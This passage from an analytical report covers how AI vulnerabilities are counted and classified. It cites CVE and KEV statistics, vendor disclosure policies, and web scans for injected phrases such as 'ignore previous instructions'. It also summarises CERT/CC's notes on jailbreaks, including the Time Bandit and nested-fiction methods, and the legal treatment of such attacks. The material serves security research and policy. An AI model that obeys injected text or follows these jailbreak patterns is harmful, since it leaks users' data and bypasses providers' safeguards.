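A third of the AI-related entries are adversarial, and the rest are ordinary flaws. The adversarial share looks high beside Ma and colleagues' audit, in which 1.4% of flaws needed a language model's help, but the two studies measured different things. Maugeri's agents matched entries to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which also covers poisoned training data and stolen models. An entry could presumably qualify because of its effect on a model, even if the attack used an ordinary bug.

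Maugeri's abstract gives no error rate for the classifier. If the agents wrongly labelled just one in 200 unrelated entries as adversarial, that would account for 630 entries, nearly the whole adversarial category. The finding that AI-related entries are a small part of the register is fairly reliable, but the split between 1.05% and 0.52% is less certain.

Most of the adversarial entries are recent. Maugeri dates the effort to disclose them to 2024, and in September 2022 Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a flaw in a machine-learning model. It concerned a Proofpoint spam filter, which an attacker could get past by first extracting a copy of the model. Researchers had been fooling image classifiers almost at will since 2013, so the count rose from one to several hundred in three years because people started recording such flaws.

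### Why the counts disagree

Other counts give very different totals. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security vendor Trend Micro, found 2,130 AI-related CVE entries in 2025, up 34.6% on the year before and more than Maugeri found in nearly five years. According to *The AI Factor*, a report from Black Kite, which sells ratings of suppliers' security, those 2,130 entries made up 4.42% of all CVE entries for the year. The security vendor Fluency Security counted only four AI-related entries in 2024, all of them prompt injections, while Trend Micro's growth rate implies about 1,580 for that year.

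The counts differ by a factor of 400 because they use different definitions, a gap too large to come from careless counting. Fluency Security counted only a very narrow core and left out what it calls secondary tooling, such as website plugins that use AI. A broad count includes any flaw in software connected with AI, so it grows whenever someone publishes a new agent framework with the usual web bugs. Neither definition is wrong, but readers can't make much of a headline about a surge in "AI vulnerabilities" without knowing which definition the count uses.

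Many security problems in AI projects are discussed and handled without anyone requesting a CVE identifier. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security-related discussions in AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Fewer than 0.1% of them, or about 310 at most, had a CVE identifier. This doesn't mean that 99.9% of vulnerabilities lack one, because keyword matching and a trained classifier picked out the discussions, and a discussion may be a question, a duplicate or a false alarm.

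Specialised databases do not fill the gap. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed them for the telecoms company Orange in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The AI Vulnerability Database listed 40 vulnerabilities, none filed after 2023. One of its few later reports concerns a model that judges the sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country, which is a fault but not really an attack. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but it mixes attacks with accidents, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

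The totals also depend on what counts as one vulnerability. A CVE entry normally describes one flaw in particular versions of a product, which works for a bug such as a missing length check. But nearly every image classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples, so the CVE list could have one entry for each classifier, one for all of them, or none. Each choice would be defensible, but the totals would differ by many thousands. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from Maugeri's 0.52% about how many models are vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

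Some participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on thought that AI vulnerabilities attract more attention than ordinary ones, which gives companies an incentive not to disclose them, or not to look for them.

### What vendors agree to accept

A company's disclosure policy tells outsiders how to report a vulnerability and which reports it wants. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from Gartner's lists for nine product categories. Gartner is a market research firm whose customers use the lists when buying software, so the sample leans towards companies that sell to large organisations and probably misses many small open-source projects.

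Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no channel for reports. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and the rest accepted reports without paying or gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks. Among model providers, 48% mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science platforms that had no channel.

Piao and colleagues divided the AI passages in those 48 policies into 422 units, each expressing one idea, and labelled them from a shared list of codes. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 randomly chosen units. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, one researcher then labelled the remaining units alone.

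The table shows how often policies put an issue in or out of scope. The figures count mentions, so the number of vendors may be slightly lower.

| Issue | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
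| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

For hallucination, the paper prints 17% in one place and 14% in another, and its own counts support 14%.

These percentages are much less reliable than they look. The 80% for adversarial examples rests on five mentions among 264 companies, and one more refusal would lower it to 67%. That is too few to show that vendors take adversarial examples more seriously than prompt injection. The ten mentions that accept prompt injection amount to less than 4% of the sample. Most of the other vendors have not said whether they accept such reports, so a researcher can find out only by sending one.

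Although the counts are small, policies clearly cover problems defined by their result more often than problems with the model's output. The first kind, such as one customer reading another's data, is in scope in 29 of 32 mentions, and the second in fewer than half. A vendor that excludes jailbreaks might therefore still pay for a crafted prompt that exposes another user's files and classify it as a data access problem.

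Vendor policies also affect the registers, because professional bug hunters have little reason to document an attack that no company will pay for or acknowledge. Piao and colleagues traced 205 AI-related policy changes, beginning in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded an AI product from its bounty. At least 20 companies changed their rules in 2024, and 13 of them explicitly added AI vulnerabilities to the reports they accept. The rise in adversarial entries that Maugeri reported starts in the same year. Nobody has tested whether the two are connected, but new rewards could produce such a rise without any change in the models. Of 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI reports, 20 used their ordinary scale, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

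Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while vendors, like academic researchers, concentrated on technical attacks. The problems the public reports most are thus among those vendors are least willing to treat as vulnerabilities.

### Flaws that attackers have used

Attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of the flaws in the CVE register. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) followed more than 100,000 entries published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, there was evidence of exploitation for 2.4% of the entries affecting 13 large US firms and about 1.5% of the rest.

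The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and AI software now appears in it regularly. Langflow, a visual tool for building AI agents, has at least five entries. CISA added the first in May 2025. Attackers had used that flaw to install cryptocurrency miners and open remote command lines, according to SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*. CISA added the second in March 2026. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that Sysdig, a cloud security vendor, saw attempts to exploit the second flaw on its decoy servers within 20 hours of disclosure.

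Three more Langflow flaws followed in 2026, one each in May (GajShield, *CISA Adds Exploited Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerabilities to KEV*), July (ThaiCERT, 2026, *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow*) and August (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*).

LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs can use many companies' models, has at least three entries in CISA's KEV catalog. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports a May 2026 entry for an SQL injection flaw. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities to KEV* describes another, for a flaw that lets an attacker inject commands. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists the third among seven flaws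 that CISA added on 2 September. That batch also included flaws in Kestra, a workflow tool, and Starlette, a general web framework that many AI servers use.

Attackers did not need to mislead a model to exploit the Langflow flaws. Expel, which sells monitoring and response services, traces them all to Langflow running code or a workflow without properly checking who had requested it. In one case, Langflow checked that the user had logged in, but not that the workflow belonged to that user.

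Expel also tracks more than 1,250 AI-related CVE entries across 50 vendors and reports exploitation evidence for 4.2% of them, or about 53. That share is well above Mosk's, but it is weak evidence that attackers prefer AI software, because Expel counts published demonstration code and high scores from a system that predicts exploitation, as well as actual attacks. Its table also lists exactly three such flaws for nine of the ten products it examines, which looks more like a choice to discuss three per product than a measurement. The 4.2% is better read as a generous upper estimate. Expel tracks 50 entries for Claude, and all the exposure is in the tools around the model, such as the coding agent, rather than in the model itself.

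### Prompt injections on the public web

An injected instruction on a web page is visible to anyone who searches for it, so researchers can measure attempts directly. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Khodayari is an independent researcher, and the other authors work at the University of Louisiana and at CISPA, a German research centre. None of them lists a security vendor as an employer. The team proceeded as follows:

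1. They compiled 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants.
2. They searched 1.2 billion pages for all of these phrases at once, and found 27,860 matches.
3. They reviewed the matches, largely by hand and in groups of similar cases, and removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss prompt injection.

This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. They came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Searches of two other services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

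Site operators wrote 81% of the prompt injections found in Common Crawl, and ordinary users wrote under 2%, for example in forum comments. Most were not attacks on the sites' visitors in any ordinary sense. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Thousands of others are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems or to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 are meant to improve somebody's reputation. About 70% of the injections are in parts of the page that browsers do not display.

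Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether such text works, in 5,200 trials with 13 models asked to summarise the pages. The highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, which shows that a sentence comes from a comment or a header, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are far below the 90% or more that adaptive attackers achieved in the laboratory, as expected, since most site owners paste in a stock phrase and never test it.

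Google, which sells AI models and so has an interest in their reputation, published a similar scan in April 2026. It used phrase matching, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. The scan mainly found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, advice to AI summarisers, and attempts to keep AI agents away, including one site that tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete a user's files, but they were crude, and some were evidently experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few pages or a great many.

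Both scans probably miss the best attacks. A search for stock phrases would have missed the EchoLeak email, for example. Common Crawl also contains no private email or company documents, and little social media. The scans do show that crude injections are already on the public web and that most of their authors are not trying to steal anything.

### Comparing the two kinds of attack

On present evidence, attackers mostly use conventional flaws to break into AI systems. They began trying one Langflow flaw within a day of its disclosure and used another to take control of servers. There are thousands of visible attempts to use adversarial inputs, but few are malicious, and only a handful of known cases had real victims, such as the attack on the coding tool Cline.

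I would not turn this into a ratio, and nor should anyone else.

CISA's catalogue and the web scans measure different things. The catalogue lists only flaws with a CVE identifier, so it omits any jailbreak without one, however widely used. The web scans count injected text but don't detect whether any real assistant followed it. Jailbreaks mostly happen in private conversations that only the provider can examine, and no public catalogue counts them.

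Attack chains also distort the counts. If an attacker uses an injected instruction to reach a conventional flaw, only the conventional flaw fits a vulnerability register, so the statistics may omit the model's role in the attack.

### More reports, and about as many attacks

AI models now also find vulnerabilities, mostly in non-AI software, and this is changing the register. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) on 30 July, participants described a sharp rise in reports during the year, in some cases tenfold or more. Many reports were duplicates or false alarms, and some cited files or functions that do not exist. Bad reports used to be easy to spot, but several participants said they now look professional. Checking reports has become the main bottleneck.

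The forum's survey was a trial run among people who chose to attend, and a minority had noticed no meaningful change, so its figures are impressions. Speakers also warned against treating a longer list as a sign of greater danger. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security pointed out that the register exists to name vulnerabilities and grows when more organisations take part. Gamblin's colleague Ben Edwards added that a finding becomes an entry only after people have reviewed and coordinated it.

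Mosk tested the warning with data in a study published in November. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk compared 13 of these firms, including Anthropic, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude, from six months before the launch to six months after it. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, adding about 36 per firm each month. The number that their own staff found rose from about 4 to 32. High-impact flaws increased even more than the total, so the increase was not due to firms reporting more trivial flaws.

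The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The rise was about 40% when measured against 26 large non-Chinese firms and only up to May. Anthropic also chose the participants, and Chinese firms disclose under different rules. But Mosk repeated the test with a pretend launch date a year earlier and found no similar jump in disclosures.

The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited did not change detectably. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months. Before the launch, that was 1.9% of the roughly 340 vulnerabilities they disclosed each month. If the total doubles and the number exploited stays the same, the share falls to just under 1%. Mosk calls this dilution. Neither a falling share of exploited vulnerabilities nor a rising total is therefore proof of whether defenders are winning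 or losing.

The counts are small, and Mosk says they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. However, in the comparison with the non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. This gives attackers more ready-made tools, even if they have not yet used them.

The surge in reports makes the AI-related share of the register harder to interpret. Most of the new entries concern products such as operating systems and browsers, so the share could fall below Maugeri's 1.57% while the number of AI-related flaws keeps rising. The register would also keep growing for some time even if nobody found another flaw. Anthropic reports that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them, whereas Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

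## How registries, vendors and the law classify adversarial inputs

Any count of AI vulnerabilities depends on what registries and vendors have agreed to record. Adversarial inputs are the hardest case for them, because a vulnerability report normally lists a product, a version and a fix. In March 2020, CERT/CC tried to report adversarial inputs without any of the three.

### A vulnerability without a vendor

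On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163. It concerns every model trained by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a model's weights to lower its loss. According to the note, an attacker who can influence what such a model classifies can make it give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing. CERT/CC called this "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and did not name or notify any vendor.

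Under the note's formal definition of the flaw, an attacker can take an input *x* with the label *y* and find another input *x*′ that differs from *x* by less than some small amount ε but gets a different label. This fails if ε is too small. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, a stop sign had a score of 0.6, and changing each of 1,000 inputs by ε lowered the score by up to 100 × ε, so no change below 0.006 per input could turn the score negative. The claim is reasonable for changes too small for a person to notice, which are the ones that matter to an attacker.

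CERT/CC estimated that an attack would take from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. Its examples include a 2019 demonstration on a closed course in which stickers on the road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. CERT/CC knew of no "specific practical solution", so it recommended adversarial training and ordinary layered defences around the model. It also warned that hiding the gradient or preprocessing the input does not work against an attacker who knows about the defence.

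It is questionable whether gradient descent causes adversarial examples. They sometimes work on models trained with a different type of algorithm, and Ilyas and colleagues traced many of them to patterns in the data. Adversarial training, the note's main remedy, also uses gradient descent.

### What would an identifier change?

The note has no CVE identifier. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if such flaws got CVE identifiers. They considered assigning an identifier either to the training algorithm or to each trained model. Three of the paper's four authors had helped write the note.

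Spring and colleagues expected little change in how people discover these flaws. But academic researchers, who had written more than 1,900 papers on the subject since 2014, would now count as finders of vulnerabilities. Security researchers usually warn a vendor privately and allow time for a fix, while machine-learning researchers tend to publish without warning anyone. Spring and colleagues thought the two practices would almost certainly conflict.

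Analysis would be harder because it normally involves finding the root cause and then working out which systems have the flaw. Researchers were still arguing about the cause, and nobody had a list of which products used which algorithm. A scanner can read a web server's version number and look up its known flaws, but it cannot detect how the model inside a product was trained.

The usual severity score would not help either. Spring and colleagues scored VU#425163 using the standard questions. An attack can come over a network, can be automated, and needs neither an account nor any action by the victim. A misled model can also affect the car or robot that uses it. With a car crash as the reasonable worst case, the score is 10.0, the maximum, even if no secrets leak. The researchers suspected that this revealed a problem with the scoring system more than an exceptionally dangerous flaw, since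 the same algorithm may also sort holiday photographs.

The greatest difficulty was that operators could not install a fix. They could restrict who submits inputs, monitor the model, or decide that the system was not worth the risk. Many organisations require every flaw that has a CVE identifier to be fixed by a deadline. An identifier for gradient descent would put these organisations in breach of their own rules for as long as they used neural networks.

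Identifying individual models would make some of this easier. Spring and colleagues considered a T-shirt whose printed pattern stops two popular object detectors from detecting the person wearing it.

| | Identifier for the algorithm | Identifier for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of identifiers | Few | Up to several hundred a year |
| Who is responsible | Unclear, because nobody owns gradient descent | Whoever published the model, though copies are hard to trace |
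| Severity score | 10.0 | Probably above 9 in most cases |
| Advice to operators | General | Specific to the task, such as using infrared cameras or requiring uniforms |

The estimate of several hundred a year was for 2020 and is probably much too low now that developers share so many models. All known models were vulnerable to an attacker who understood their defences, so every new release would have an unresolved entry from the start. Spring and colleagues worried that researchers might respond by withholding their models.

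### By the letter of the rules

Spring and colleagues also tested the note against the CVE rules in force in 2020. Under one rule, an issue should be treated as a vulnerability if it violated a product's security policy. They suggested that a classifier's policy could be a maximum acceptable error rate. An attacker can push the error rate above that limit by submitting inputs that would otherwise be rare.

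Another rule covered flaws that came from a specification shared by many products. Each unsafe product got its own identifier if the specification could be implemented safely; otherwise, the specification got a single identifier. Floating-point arithmetic belongs in the first group because programmers know how to handle rounding safely. Training a model by gradient descent belonged in the second because nobody knew a safe way to do it.

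VU#425163 qualified for one CVE identifier under this reading, but several of CERT/CC's own analysts thought it fitted better in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of weaknesses. They reasoned that gradient descent has no owner, that many models never receive an attacker's input, and that a deadline to fix the flaw would be pointless. Spring and colleagues left open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

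CVE-2019-8760 was arguably already an identifier for a flaw in a model. It concerns Face ID, Apple's face recognition for unlocking phones, and Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple released no details, so it is hard to tell how closely the flaw resembled an adversarial example.

### CERT/CC on jailbreaks

CERT/CC applied the same broad approach to language models in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), which describes a jailbreak called Time Bandit. The user asks about a historical period, preferably in the 1800s or 1900s, and gradually moves on to forbidden subjects while pretending the conversation is still set in the past.

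When CERT/CC's staff tried it, ChatGPT repeatedly removed their prompt with a notice that it violated the usage policies, then answered it anyway, several times in a row. One component of the service had evidently detected the violation, but that did not stop the answer. This part of the failure looks like a conventional flaw, since a programmer could make the service wait for that component's result before answering.

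CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) listed eight services affected by a jailbreak that places one fictional scenario inside another, and seven affected by a second jailbreak. In the second, the user asks how the model should *not* reply to a request and then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions. Nearly identical wording worked on all the affected services, although different companies had trained the models. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own.

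DeepSeek apparently agreed with CERT/CC that the prompts worked but disputed the classification, calling the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability". The note therefore lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, even though CERT/CC's description includes it among the affected services.

In response to Time Bandit, an OpenAI spokesperson told CERT/CC that the company was making its models "more robust against exploits, including jailbreaks". Ten months later, OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its policy on CVE identifiers.

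### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument against assigning CVEs to models. NVIDIA publishes models as well as the software that runs them, so it would have to deal with many of the entries if models received CVEs. The argument has three parts.

When someone alters a stop sign or writes a jailbreak, the model still works as designed, using the same parameters that training produced. NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, where the flaw is in the web page, not the database.

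An attacker with unrestricted access can mislead any machine-learning model, copy its behaviour or recover some of its training data. Users would therefore learn only that a model is a machine-learning model from a registry entry listing these weaknesses.

Finally, an identifier should help someone fix a problem. Developers can restrict access, monitor queries and filter outputs, all in the application, so NVIDIA would assign any identifier to the application or framework. If a pickle file runs code while loading, the identifier would likewise go to the software that opens the file.

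NVIDIA makes one exception, for cases where someone deliberately poisons the training data to plant a reproducible backdoor. The affected weights are then a discrete object that an identifier could track. Even then, NVIDIA would often prefer to check where data and models came from.

### Replies to NVIDIA

The exception weakens the first argument, since a model with a backdoor also applies its parameters as training left them. NVIDIA makes the exception because a backdoor belongs to particular files that a user can find and replace. The case for assigning an identifier therefore depends on whether it would be useful, not on whether the model's arithmetic is correct.

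NVIDIA also describes only part of the CVE definition when it says that a vulnerability must be a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The current rules add CERT/CC's broader wording, under which violating a security policy is enough. An assistant that forwards a private inbox to a stranger meets that test regardless of where the cause is.

The register also includes flaws that aren't unique to one product. Spring and colleagues pointed out that it has entries for Bluetooth (CVE-2019-9506) and the MD5 algorithm (CVE-2004-2761). MD5 turns a file into a short fingerprint, and an attacker can construct two different files with the same fingerprint. Every correct implementation of MD5 has this flaw. No patch can remove it without turning MD5 into a different algorithm, so the remedy is to stop using MD5.

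This precedent answers the objection that an identifier must point to a patch. But people who abandoned MD5 could switch to a better method of making fingerprints, while a carmaker has no equally good alternative to neural networks for recognising signs. NVIDIA could fairly reply that an entry advising everyone to stop using neural networks would be useless.

However, the CVE rules allow a vulnerability to receive an identifier even if it has no fix. The CVE Program announced in 2024 that organisations should assign an identifier when a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or when it requires "action or risk assessment" by outsiders. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model might want to assess the risk of adversarial examples even if the developer cannot remove it.

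NVIDIA's strongest point is that the entry belongs under the application. The email assistant's developer chose to let a model that reads strangers' messages also send email, and can change that, so an identifier for the assistant gives its operators useful information. But NVIDIA's own comparison with SQL injection implies that the malicious email exploits a vulnerability in the application.

### How the CVE Program decides

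The CVE Program leaves most decisions to several hundred organisations, including many vendors, which it authorises to assign identifiers within an agreed scope. Its 2024 rules introduced a ban on deciding a case solely by the type of technology, such as AI.

Under the same rules, the organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, decides first whether to assign an identifier. If it refuses, another organisation with a suitable scope may assign one. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a dispute, not about AI, in which a vendor did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability, but the organisation acting for the researcher published a record anyway. An adversarial input could therefore also receive an identifier after a vendor refuses to assign one.

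The program has struggled to say more about AI. In January 2025 its AI Working Group was drafting a position on identifiers, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The group asked its members in which cases they would assign one, and the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results", even though the members were specialists working from the same rules. The group published a blog post on 18 February and asked other organisations for feedback.

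By October it had a draft playbook for companies that release AI products. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that month record that the draft covered unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection, and that the group thought most problems arise in applications rather than models, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The board had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. In April 2026, MITRE's new web pages on AI weaknesses cited the February 2025 blog post as the CVE Program's guidance and did not mention a playbook, so the draft had probably not become official guidance by then.

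Individual organisations have assigned identifiers to adversarial inputs case by case. GCVE lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software projects, that let an attacker use prompt injection to copy a private problem report (CVE-2024-3303). Another entry, from November 2026, concerns REMS, a monitoring product whose assistant reveals the developer's hidden prompt, but directly leaks nothing else, when a user tells it to ignore its rules.

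In a third case, the model and the application can be hard to separate. On 25 November 2026, Amazon published CVE-2026-136267 for Kiro Web, its hosted tool for programmers. Crafted content could make an agent repeat text that ran commands in a customer's development environment. The entry lists five models that might do this, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon assigned the identifier to Kiro Web, as NVIDIA would recommend, even though the attack depended on which model the customer had chosen.

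### The catalogue of weaknesses

Many CERT/CC analysts wanted to put adversarial examples in the CWE catalogue, which already had an entry for them. CWE-1039 covers products that use machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise things but do not properly handle inputs modified to mislead it, such as an altered stop sign.

GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* shows how organisations have used this category. Microsoft applied it to CVE-2025-26644, a flaw in Windows Hello that lets an unauthorised person fool the sign-in system. Microsoft listed the affected versions and released corrected ones, so it handled at least one flaw of this type like an ordinary software vulnerability. Cisco used the same category for a flaw in how its Snort software inspects file transfers, though that entry doesn't mention machine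 learning.

Prompt injection has a separate entry, CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot distinguish the data from the developer's instructions. MITRE classifies it under command injection, the broader group of flaws in which outside text changes a command.

According to the advice that comes with the entry, analysts should use it only if the product failed to neutralise outside text while building the prompt. If the main problem is a jailbreak, or a third-party source that the product should not have trusted, the root cause may be a different weakness. The second case includes indirect prompt injection, the method used in most of the attacks on AI assistants described earlier. The catalogue's prompt injection entry may therefore be the wrong one for the email that makes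 an assistant forward an inbox.

This makes some sense. "Neutralise" suggests that the developer could have made the text harmless, as a parameterised query makes input harmless to a database. But according to the entry itself, a model often has no way to tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones. If so, the developer's mistake was to give the model access to both untrusted email and a sending tool, and no treatment of the text would have corrected that.

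Organisations do not always follow such advice. By early December 2026, 32 CVE entries cited CWE-1427. One of them concerns IBM i, an operating system for business computers. It describes a program that calls a library without specifying which copy to use, and has no apparent connection with language models. Counts of AI vulnerabilities by CWE number will include a few errors like this and Cisco's.

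MITRE lists two more AI weaknesses in CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*. One is failing to check a model's output, and the other is choosing settings that make the output too unreliable. CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* adds 13 ordinary software weaknesses that often occur in AI products, such as cross-site scripting and unsafe file loading. By this classification, the table assistants that ran a stranger's code have an ordinary software weakness.

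MITRE admits it still has difficulty distinguishing attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. Prompt injection, for example, is an attacker's action rather than a programmer's mistake such as a missing length check. Yet MITRE plays down the distinction between instructions and data that many AI researchers emphasise. It treats insecure behaviour as a weakness whether it comes from code, design, configuration or training data, so a model can have a weakness even if all the code runs correctly.

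Version 5.0 of the CWE catalogue, announced on 28 October (*News & Events*, 2026), lets entries name stages of AI development. The entry for prompt injection lists training as one stage where the weakness can arise, if the developers did not prepare the model for malicious inputs. NVIDIA, by contrast, looks for the weakness only in the software around the model.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI may assign CVE identifiers for its own products. Its policy of 20 November 2025 excludes from CVE assignment problems such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content rules, although it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities" (OpenAI, 2025). It asks people to report these through other channels.

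OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks does not obviously break the CVE rule about types of technology, because it is based on the kind of harm jailbreaks do. OpenAI includes technical flaws in its AI products if they could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its disagreement with CERT/CC is over whether a rule about content is a security policy. A rule against customers reading each other's files clearly is one. A ban on getting instructions for making a weapon resembles one because it restricts what people may do with the service, but breaking the ban exposes no customer's data and damages no system.

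OpenAI's policy does not mention prompt injection by name. An email with injected instructions that made an AI system copy someone's files would harm confidentiality, so it seems to be within the policy's scope. It might still get no identifier, because OpenAI generally does not assign them for problems on its own servers. ShadowLeak, the 2025 attack that made ChatGPT's research agent send out the contents of an inbox, was one such problem.

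Other companies have assigned identifiers to problems on their servers, even when customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, and Amazon assigned one to the flaw in Kiro Web. A search of the register would therefore find EchoLeak, but might not find an equally serious attack on ChatGPT because of OpenAI's policy.

### US law: access and damage

The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Broadly, a court applying it asks whether someone accessed a computer without authorisation, exceeded their authorised access, or intentionally caused damage by sending a program, information or a command. The court does not ask whether the system had a bug.

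*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), written by lawyers and computer scientists, examines how this law applies to adversarial examples. Its scenarios include an altered stop sign, voice commands hidden in an advertisement, and make-up that defeats a shop's face recognition.

The person who alters the stop sign never logs in to the car or touches its computer, so it is awkward to call this access. The law's damage provision is broader, because it defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. One could argue that a misread sign impairs the integrity of the car's information, and that the light reaching the camera counts as a transmission. But the same argument might also make it hacking to wear make-up in a shop to avoid face recognition.

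Calo and colleagues warned that if the law does not treat tricking a model as hacking, some harmful attacks may go unpunished and companies may have less reason to secure their models. They also saw a risk in treating it as hacking, because the law may then deter researchers who test models for flaws. Either way, someone who causes a crash by altering a road sign would face other charges that do not depend on computers.

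In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) focused on the legal risks to researchers. At the time, US appeals courts disagreed about whether people who had permission to use a computer broke the law if they used it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who copied a model by querying it, against the provider's terms, might have broken the law under the broad interpretation but might not have under the narrow one. Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow interpretation, and argued that this would be better for security.

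In *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021, the US Supreme Court ruled by six to three that Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had not exceeded authorised access when he searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down.

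An ordinary user has permission to use a chatbot. A jailbreak makes the model write something it should have refused to write, but it does not open a file that is off limits to the user. After *Van Buren*, a jailbreak alone is therefore probably not unauthorised access, although it may break the provider's terms of service. A prompt that retrieves another customer's files fits the offence much better. So does an email that makes an assistant send out the contents of someone's inbox, because the email's sender never had permission to read them.

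Extracting a system's hidden instructions is harder to classify. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search service for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in a federal court in Massachusetts under the CFAA and trade secret law. The complaint alleged that someone at Pathway had used a doctor's identification number to get in and had then used prompt injection to extract the system's instructions. The allegations combine two acts. Using a false identity to get past a registration check resembles using a stolen password, whatever the person types afterwards. It is less clear whether a properly registered doctor who typed the same prompts would have entered a part of the system that was off limits.

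In *Van Buren*, the Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too. A model's trained refusal falls somewhere between the two, because the developer intends it as a barrier but it doesn't always work, and a polite rewording may get past it. A court that required a technical barrier would have to decide whether a tendency to refuse counts as one.

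Under a policy that the US Justice Department announced in May 2022, prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research, which the policy defines as research into a "security flaw or vulnerability". Someone who tests chatbots for jailbreaks would therefore have a practical reason to prefer CERT/CC's classification to OpenAI's.

### EU law: a duty to be resilient

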